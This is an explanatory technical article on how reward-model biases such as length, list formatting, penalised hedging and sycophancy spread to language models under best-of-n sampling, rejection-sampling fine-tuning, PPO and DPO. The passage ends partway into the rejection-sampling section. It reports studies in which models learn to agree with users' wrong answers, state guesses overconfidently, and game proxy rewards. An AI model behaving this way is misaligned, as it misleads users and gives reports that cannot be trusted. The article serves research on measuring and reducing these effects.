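# How best-of-n sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, PPO and DPO pass reward-model biases to language models

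## Reward models, their biases, and four ways to optimize against them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Developers use reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. About 80,000 human comparisons are enough to train a reward model, which can then score millions of answers. The language model being optimized is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It defines a probability distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The same model before optimization is called the *base policy* or reference policy, $\pi_0$.

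Reward models often score answers higher for features that people do not want, or want less of, such as bold text, length, or agreement with a user's mistake. Optimization makes high-scoring answers more common, and these features along with them. How much more common the features become depends on the reward model and the optimization method. Four widely used methods are best-of-n sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

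### From comparisons to scores

The training data for a reward model are comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks one, which gives a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The usual way to turn picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a simple picture of the rater, who perceives each answer's true reward plus some random noise and picks the larger sum. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability of the pick is

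$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which means minimizing the loss

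$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

For a pair with score gap $\Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$, training widens the gap, and the loss's gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$. This is close to 1 when the network confidently ranks the pair wrong and close to 0 when it confidently ranks the pair right. Because the loss depends only on gaps, adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

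This loss doesn't depend on why a rater preferred an answer. Two answers to a prompt differ in dozens of ways, and the label records only which one won. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set and found that when only one answer used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could detect only lists would minimize the loss by giving them a bonus of $\ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ points. The bonus would be the same whether raters liked the lists themselves or the answers with lists happened to be more thorough. A real reward model detects much more than lists and can in principle reward thoroughness separately. But lists are easy to detect and thoroughness is hard to detect, so the model will probably still give some of the reward for thoroughness to lists.

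*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into a small number of interpretable features, to find what distinguishes preferred from rejected answers in seven preference datasets, with length held constant. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that stressed sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The examples suggest that raters were marking down these answers for straying off topic, since the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Opposition to sustainability itself is probably not the reason, as 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, even when a user asks about it.

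### Measured biases in current reward models

A *reward-model bias* is a feature of an answer that the reward model systematically scores higher or lower even though it makes the answer neither better nor worse. Researchers usually measure a bias by comparing the scores of paired answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared answers to 1,000 prompts, written with and without the word "AI". The reward model it tested gave the answers with the word an average score of 5.84, against 5.23 for those without it, and scored them higher in 76.9% of pairs.

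Paired tests can miss a link between a word and higher scores. Four other reward models in the same work passed this test, more often scoring the version without the word higher. But among the answers a policy produced during best-of-n sampling, all four gave higher average scores to those containing the word, presumably because these answers also tended to have other features that scored well.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent set of measurements, taken on five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and share a training procedure but start from different language models. One of these three led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth model comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older and much weaker model from 2023, built on the DeBERTa network.

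The length test used grade-school math problems and compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two correct ones, a concise version of about 171 words and a padded version of about 477. Padding should not matter, since the answer stays correct. But the DeBERTa model scored the concise correct answer above the wrong one at chance level, and scored the padded one above it 84% of the time. The four newer models had the opposite bias and scored the correct answer above the wrong one less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

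The sign of a length bias can also change with the setting. Padding lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy by 25 points in the math test, but the model's scores rise with length across RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.37). Longer answers in that benchmark may simply be better, so the correlation does not cancel the math result. Still, "length bias" means little unless we know which answers were compared.

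The reward models penalized hedging, a bias toward overconfidence. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated flatly, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. On multiple-choice math questions, the leaderboard-topping Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer higher only 26.5% of the time, well below chance. When both answers were wrong, and hedging was therefore more honest, it favored the hedged version in 0.7% of cases. The one exception was the Allen Institute model, which favored hedged wrong answers on one of the four question sets.

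The sycophancy test used only questions for which the reward model already scored the right answer highest, then added a user's opinion to the prompt. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models scored it highest in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the right answer, the DeBERTa model scored it highest only 60% of the time, so the added opinion seems to disrupt that model's scores more than it pulls them toward the user's view. The Allen Institute model looks more sycophantic, since it favored the user's suggestion 58% of the time when it was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was right.

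When the prompt listed the options, accuracy also depended on the position of the correct one. The DeBERTa model favored the last option, and the other four favored the first over the last. The size of the effect varied greatly with the questions. When the options were listed in a running sentence, moving the correct one from first to last changed the top Skywork model's accuracy by 24 points on math questions but did not change it on another question set.

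The last bias concerns the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, the researchers computed how probable each answer was under one of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text to which Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, assigns especially high probability. This is the least conclusive of the five results because the other tests hold the content roughly fixed, whereas here the text typical of Qwen2.5-7B might also be better.

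The table gives the main figures from Fein and colleagues. The position column shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer slots on multiple-choice math.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Sides with user's wrong answer | Spread across answer positions (points) | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B style |
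|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% | 27.7 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% | 17.2 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% | 7.8 | 0.24 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% | 10.8 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% | 7.6 | 0.25 |

A simple edit to the reward model's internal activations removes much of the length, hedging and order biases, but not of the other two. Fein and colleagues measured biases that a policy could pick up, but they did not train policies against these reward models, so their figures don't show how much of each bias a policy would learn.

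### Biases from raters and biases from training

Some of these biases reproduce human preferences. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) observed in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly favor lists, links, bold text and emojis. Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold) raises an answer's win rate by 19 points on LMArena, a site where users vote between two models' answers.

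Other biases have no such backing. Bharadwaj and colleagues separated the two kinds by showing the same pairs of answers to reward models and to people. They had a language model rewrite answers to add more of one feature, then collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. With lists, the reward models mostly sided with the human majority, disagreeing on about one pair in eight. With length, people chose the wordier version 33.7% of the time and the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. Extra length had a correlation of -0.09 with human choices and 0.67 with the reward models' choices. Jargon shows how a small tilt in the training data can grow. When only one of the two training answers had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, people chose the jargon-heavy version about 21% of the time, and the reward models chose it more than twice as often.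 The human sample is small, and these people had not labeled the training data, but gaps this large are hard to explain as noise.

A reward model's bias can even predate the comparisons it is trained on. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed that the choice of that model affects the reward model's biases. The researchers used reward models to score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and to 53 variations on it. Those built on Google's Gemma tended to favor words such as "love", and those built on Meta's Llama words such as "freedom". The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical comparisons and settings, so raters could not be the source of any difference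 within a pair. The gap narrowed during training but did not close with 77,000 comparisons. Closing it took roughly 100,000 or more, and even then reward models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, differed from both.

Better training can reduce a reward model's biases about length or jargon by bringing the model closer to its raters. It does not remove a preference for lists that the raters share, and whether that preference should be called a "bias" is debatable. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to bullet points, unlike the majority, so a reward model that always favors lists is wrong for those raters.

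### The four methods

**Best-of-n sampling** draws $n$ answers to each prompt from the base policy, scores them with the reward model, and gives the user the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. This takes extra compute on every request, and the reward model has to stay in use for as long as the system runs.

**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** makes the same kind of selection during training. The policy generates several answers to each of many training prompts, the reward model scores them, and supervised training teaches the policy to imitate the high-scoring ones. This changes the policy's weights, so it can then answer in one attempt without the reward model.

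**PPO** is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights in small steps to make answers with above-average scores more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from the base policy, weighted by the *KL coefficient* $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ means strong optimization.

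**DPO** trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. People can make these choices, but here the reward model scores both answers and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. Training then changes the weights to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the base policy. The reward model is used only before training, and DPO keeps only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

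PPO is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on answers that the current policy generates and the reward model scores during training. DPO in this form is *offline*, because its dataset is complete before training begins. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is offline within each round, though developers often run several rounds with fresh answers. PPO can therefore reward a new habit as soon as it emerges during training, while offline training can only act on habits already in its data.

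### Measuring what reaches the policy

Comparing the methods fairly requires a measure of how far each has moved the policy. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

which comes out in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one with bullet points and one in plain prose. The base policy gives the bulleted one 20% of the time and the optimized policy 60%. The divergence is then

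$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.2} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.8} \approx 0.66 - 0.28 = 0.38 \text{ nats}.$$

Going from bullets 20% of the time to bullets every time would take a KL divergence of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. If the base policy had used bullets only 1% of the time, the same end point would take $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats, because the rarer a habit is at the start, the larger the divergence needed to make it universal. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the answers, not on their content. If the two possible answers were a correct and an incorrect one, a shift from 20% to 60% correct would take 0.38 nats, the same as a shift from 20% to 60% bullets.

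For the habit itself, the natural quantity is the *bias rate*, the share of a policy's answers that show the biased feature. *Transmission* is the change in that rate caused by optimizing against the reward model:

$$T = \Pr_{\pi}(\text{feature}) - \Pr_{\pi_0}(\text{feature}).$$

In the bullet-point example it is +40 percentage points. It can also be negative, for example if a reward model penalizes hedging and so makes hedged answers rarer.

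Transmission is easy to confuse with *overoptimization*, which concerns quality. Experiments on overoptimization track the *proxy reward*, which is the score being optimized, and the *gold reward*, which counts as the truth in the experiment and comes from human judgment or a stronger model standing in for it. Both usually rise early in training. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

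Either can happen without the other. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread through ChatGPT with little harm to the answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the signal scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, however, mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also attributes the habit partly to answers with goblins that ended up in the data for later supervised training, so not all of the increase is transmission in the strict sense.

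A habit like this could appear in every answer while the gold reward keeps rising, as long as the answers improve in other ways. The gold reward can also drop without any single bias rate changing much, if the policy picks up many small faults that are each too rare or too subtle to stand out. And when the raters who supply the gold reward share the bias, as many do with lists, more lists will raise the gold reward, and only a direct count of lists will show the change.

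## Best-of-n sampling and the rule that decides which biases grow

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest of the four methods to analyze because it involves no training. The base policy could have written every answer the user sees. Selection only makes some answers more common and others rarer, and the size of the change depends on how each answer ranks among the base policy's other answers to the same prompt.

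### Reweighting by rank and reweighting by score

Let $U(y)$ be the *reward quantile* of an answer $y$, the probability that a new answer from the base policy to the same prompt scores no higher than $y$. For $y$ to reach the user, it has to turn up in one of the $n$ draws, and the other $n-1$ draws all have to score lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n therefore gives each answer the probability

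$$\pi_n(y \mid x) = n\,U(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y \mid x).$$

With $n=16$, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as common as before, and an answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as common. Anything below about the 83rd percentile becomes rarer. The median answer falls to about 1/2,000 of its old probability.

The KL divergence follows from the same formula. It is the average of $\ln\big(n\,U^{n-1}\big)$ over the winning answers, and among winners $\ln U$ averages $-1/n$, so

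$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 0.19 nats at $n=2$, 1.84 at $n=16$ and 4.55 at $n=256$. Many papers treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound, because the base policy can write the same answer more than once. If a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes", selection can at most make every answer "yes", however large $n$ gets. That is a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but the formula gives 1.84 at $n=16$ and keeps growing. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. The error is negligible for answers several paragraphs long, but it can be large for one-word answers and multiple-choice questions.

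PPO with a KL penalty and DPO aim at a different distribution, the one that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. Its solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

This is because the objective equals $\beta \ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is negative unless $\pi = \pi_\beta$, where it is zero, so $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the objective. Real training gets only part of the way to this KL-regularized optimum, but the optimum shows which direction the penalty and the reward push the policy.

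Best-of-n reweights answers by rank, while the KL-regularized optimum reweights them by score. Under the KL-regularized optimum, a one-point lead multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and by 55 at $\beta=0.25$. If a developer doubled every score, best-of-n would return the same answers, but the KL-regularized optimum would change as if $\beta$ had been halved.

### The covariance rule

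Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ under a policy is the bias rate. Under best-of-n this average is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g\,nU^{n-1}]$. The factor $nU^{n-1}$ averages to 1 under the base policy, since probabilities have to sum to 1. Transmission is therefore

$$T_n = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[g\,nU^{n-1}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[nU^{n-1}\big] = n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,U^{n-1}\big).$$

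The same steps with the exponential weight give

$$T_\beta = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove both results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In words, a behavior grows only if it is overrepresented among the base policy's high-reward answers. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a large $\beta$ means strong optimization. The formulas here are converted from their notation.)

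Selection can spread any feature that correlates with reward, even if the reward model doesn't reward the feature itself. For example, four reward models in *Alignment Tampering* tended to penalize the word "AI", but selection can still spread the word if it tends to appear alongside features that raise the score.

For $n=2$ the covariance reduces to something easy to measure. Suppose a share $p$ of the base policy's answers have the feature, and an answer with it outscores an answer without it with probability $w$. The winner has the feature if both draws have it, which happens with probability $p^2$, or if exactly one does and wins, with probability $2p(1-p)w$. Subtracting $p$ leaves

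$$T_2 = p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

The feature spreads if it wins more than half of these mixed comparisons.

The KL-regularized optimum has a similar form. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with the feature and $m_0$ the average among answers without it. Then

$$T_\beta = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}.$$

Equivalently, optimization multiplies the odds of the feature by $m_1/m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ in both formulas is zero when the base policy always or never shows the feature. So if the base policy gives the right answer whatever the user suggests, optimization has almost no sycophancy to amplify, even if the reward model is badly biased.

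When optimization is weak, meaning $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$ and the formula simplifies further:

$$T_\beta \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without the feature. In this regime only the gap between the two averages matters.

### A worked example

Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers end with an emoji, and the reward model adds one point to the score of each of these answers. The rest of the score is the answer's true quality, which follows a standard normal distribution and is independent of whether the answer ends with an emoji.

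With two draws, an answer with an emoji beats one without 76% of the time, so the emoji rate rises by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (2 \times 0.76 - 1)$, or almost 5 points, to about 15%. Larger $n$ requires numerical integration, which gives 34% at $n=16$.

The KL-regularized optimum is simpler because quality is independent of emojis, so it cancels out of $m_1/m_0$ and leaves $e^{1/\beta}$. The base policy's odds of using emojis are 1 to 9, so the optimum's emoji rate is $e^{1/\beta}/(9+e^{1/\beta})$. That is 23% at $\beta=1$, 45% at $\beta=0.5$ and 86% at $\beta=0.25$. The KL divergences of these three policies from the base policy are 0.6, 2.4 and 9.6 nats, mostly because of the shift toward higher quality.

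A fairer comparison sets $\beta$ so that the KL-regularized optimum has the same KL divergence as best-of-n:

| $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Emoji rate, best-of-n | Emoji rate, KL-regularized optimum | Highest rate best-of-n could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 20% | 24% | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 34% | 39% | 81% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 48% | 52% | 99.9% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 60% | 63% | 100% |

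Best-of-n transmits a little less of the bias at every distance, but it also earns less reward, because the KL-regularized optimum by definition has the highest average reward at its distance. If $\beta$ is instead set to match the average reward of best-of-16, the emoji rates are 36% and 34%. In this example, the two methods add nearly the same amount of bias per point of reward.

*Sample, Don't Search* offers a shortcut for converting one method's setting into the other's. Under what *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) calls "strong assumptions", best-of-n resembles the KL-regularized optimum with

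$$\beta \approx \sigma \Big/ \left(\sqrt{2\ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the emoji example, $n=16$ corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.65$, and the optimum at that $\beta$ has an emoji rate of 34%, the same as best-of-16. The conversion is rougher for small $n$. At $n=2$ it predicts 12%, and the true figure is 15%.

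The bias also lowers the quality of the answers. With an unbiased reward model, best-of-16 would return answers 1.77 standard deviations better than the base policy's average. The emoji bonus reduces this to 1.64, because the reward model sometimes scores an answer with an emoji above a better one without.

### Why best-of-n cannot spread rare habits far

The last column of the table is a ceiling that holds for any reward model. For the winning answer to have a feature, at least one of the $n$ draws must have it, so the rate after selection is at most

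$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

This ceiling hardly matters for common features, but it is severe for rare ones. If 0.1% of the base policy's answers have a feature, best-of-16 cannot raise the rate above 1.6%, however strongly the reward model favors it. The ceiling doesn't reach 50% until $n=693$. The 1.6% limit also holds if 0.1% is the average over prompts with different rates, because the ceiling rises more and more slowly as $p$ increases.

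The KL-regularized optimum has no such ceiling. A four-point bonus with $\beta=0.5$ would raise the same feature from 0.1% to 75% of answers, if the rest of the reward is again independent of it.

Features that the reward model penalizes have a matching floor. Best-of-n can avoid such a feature only if at least one draw lacks it, so the rate after selection is at least $p^n$. Best-of-n therefore does little to remove very common features. A feature found in 99% of the base policy's answers will still be in at least 85% after best-of-16.

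### When strong optimization reverses the direction

Stronger optimization does not always produce more of a given feature, though it does in the emoji example. Large $n$ and small $\beta$ put most of the weight on the highest-scoring answers, which may be very different from answers that score merely above average.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case that shows this. Suppose that 10% of answers have a feature and all of those score 1. Of the other answers, 1% score 5 and the rest score 0. Answers with the feature have the higher average, 1 against 0.05, so weak optimization ($\beta=2$) raises the feature's rate to 14%. Under stronger optimization ($\beta=0.5$), the rare five-point answers dominate, and the rate falls to 0.4%.

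Under best-of-n, the feature's rate also rises and then falls, but the reversal comes at a different point. The rate is 71% at $n=16$, back to 10% at $n=256$, and 1% at $n=500$. If the rare answers scored 1.1 instead of 5, these rates would stay the same because the ranking would not change. But the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta=0.5$ would show the feature in 43% of answers instead of 0.4%. Average scores, or a test at small $n$, can therefore give the wrong prediction about whether strong optimization will make a feature more or less common.

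### Sycophancy under the Claude 2 preference model

The main early experiment on how bias passes from a reward model to a language model in a production system concerned sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) optimized against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, released in 2023. This reward model, which they called a preference model, was trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. They tracked three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy means praising a text more when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it. Answer sycophancy means shifting toward an answer the user has suggested. Mimicry means repeating a user's mistake, in this case crediting a poem to the wrong poet.

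To test best-of-n sampling, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the preference model to pick the best of $n$, for $n$ = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Answer sycophancy and mimicry fell as $n$ grew. Feedback sycophancy rose, according to the paper's Alignment Forum summary. The paper also measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 itself, where feedback sycophancy and mimicry both rose.

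With the same preference model, mimicry went down under best-of-n and up under reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues left the explanation to later work. The covariance rule suggests that the difference may come from the base policy and the prompts, since the covariance depends on them as well as on the reward model, and the two experiments differed in both. Reinforcement learning also optimizes harder than best-of-32 usually does, which could by itself change the direction of the effect. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference model can't be the only source.

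Comparing two scorers within best-of-n is more informative. The researchers made a second, less sycophantic scorer by adding a short exchange before the dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The original preference model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than this second scorer. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy compared with the base policy but still leave more than a better scorer would.

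Best-of-n sampling can't remove a habit that appears in every sample, as an experiment in the same work illustrates. The researchers instructed the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to agree persuasively with the user's misconceptions, then drew 4,096 answers for each. For the hardest misconceptions, the answer chosen by the Claude 2 preference model was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An oracle that always prefers truthful answers still chose a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 answers in those cases corrected the user.

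### Testing whether reward tilt predicts the direction

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule directly using Sharma and colleagues' question sets, which draw on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's view and 64 with instructions to be accurate and correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the correcting ones. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

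They then split the prompts by the sign of this tilt and ran best-of-n with a different policy that had no special instructions. The share of sycophantic answers rose with $n$ on prompts where the tilt favored agreement and fell where it favored correction. The theory does not guarantee this result, because the tilt is a gap in average reward and its sign determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only for weak KL-regularized optimization, while best-of-n depends on how the answers rank. The tilt also predicted the direction for ordinary answers from one model even though it was measured on instructed answers from another.

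The 30–40% figure is less certain than the sign test. The instruction to support the user may also have made the answers warmer, more assertive or longer, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the tilt could be a preference for that style. The reward models are also old and small, although the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested still often favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion.

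The researchers also found that a public PPO-trained version of the starting policy was more sycophantic than the starting policy itself. This fits the theory only loosely. If 60–70% of prompts tilt toward correction, then going by the count alone, sycophancy should fall on average. It can still rise if the tilts toward agreement are larger, or if they fall on prompts where the policy is about equally likely to agree or correct.

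If a reward model fits its raters perfectly under the Bradley-Terry model, any tilt toward agreement comes from the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers then equals the average log-odds with which raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or two correcting ones, don't affect the gap.

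The gap can be negative even when raters pick agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correcting one 60% of the time, and that the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then pick agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$. Weak KL-regularized optimization would make agreement slightly rarer. Best-of-2 would make it more common, because it picks the higher-scoring answer regardless of the margin, and nine in ten agreeing answers score higher than a correcting one.

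Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is worse when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, since a rater who shares the user's misconception will tend to favor the answer that repeats it. They derive a penalty on agreement that would stop optimization from increasing sycophancy.

### Softer selection

Plain best-of-n always takes the top answer, and a developer can control its strength only by changing $n$. *Soft best-of-n* adds a second control. It draws $n$ answers as before, but then picks one at random, with probabilities that favor higher scores:

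$$\Pr(\text{pick } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n. For very large $\beta$ the pick is uniform, which is the same as sampling once from the base policy. The symbol is the same as for the KL coefficient because, with enough draws, soft best-of-n reproduces the KL-regularized optimum at that $\beta$. (Papers on the method disagree about notation, and some use the inverse.)

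*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the optimum to soft best-of-n is at most $\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\big(\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)$, and that no general bound can shrink faster than $1/n$. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 nats takes 14 draws at $\beta=0.5$ and 132 at $\beta=0.25$. The ceiling on rare features also applies to soft best-of-n, because the answer still comes from $n$ draws.

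Softer selection helps most when the reward model is bad. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a 1-billion-parameter language model to prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and had another language model judge how harmless the selected answers were. With a weak reward model, plain best-of-n did worse at large $n$, and soft selection limited the decline. According to their theory, if the reward model ranks answers perfectly, softening only lowers the reward, so plain best-of-n is better.

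However, softening weakens all selection by the reward model, for quality as well as for emojis or flattery. In the emoji example, soft best-of-n with $\beta=1$ would bring the emoji rate toward 23% instead of 100% as $n$ grows, but it would also cap the gain in quality at one standard deviation.

### Choosing n by the hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the *hacking threshold* as the selection strength beyond which overoptimization begins. They prove that, as $n$ increases, the average gold reward under best-of-n can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, there is a single best $n$.

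Let $g^*(u)$ be the average gold reward of answers at proxy-reward quantile $u$. The quantile of the winning answer has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the best $n$ is where the derivative of the average gold reward with respect to $n$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 g^*(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The term $1+n\ln u$ is negative below the quantile $e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it. At $n=16$, this quantile is the 94th percentile. Raising $n$ slightly moves probability from answers below it to answers above it, which improves gold reward only as long as the answers above have higher gold reward on average. For soft best-of-n with a fixed $n$, the corresponding condition is that gold reward and proxy quantile have zero covariance among the selected answers.

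Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, solves these conditions numerically. It needs only a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, not the language model's probabilities. The gold scores can come from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, and HedgeTune needs to be calibrated only once. Khalaf and colleagues also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which sets the number of samples to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. It has only one parameter to tune, and if rewards are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the KL-regularized optimum with the same average reward.

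In a synthetic test, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made proxy and gold scores disagree only among the top 5%. Well-tuned soft selection gave roughly 10% more gold reward than plain best-of-n from about $n=50$ on. In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a larger gold reward model, with a quarter of the labels flipped in some runs. When the gold reward peaked and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was no optimization.

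Stopping at the hacking threshold keeps the gold reward from falling, but it doesn't necessarily limit a bias. The emoji example has no hacking threshold if the gold reward is quality. At any given score, average quality equals the score minus the share of answers with an emoji, and that share rises by at most 0.25 for each extra point of score. Average quality therefore rises with score throughout the range, and it keeps improving with $n$. HedgeTune would select the largest $n$ the developer can run. At $n=256$, 60% of answers would contain an emoji, up from 10%.

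## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning moves the selection step of best-of-n sampling into training. A round has four steps:

1. Sample $k$ answers from the current policy to each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them with the reward model.
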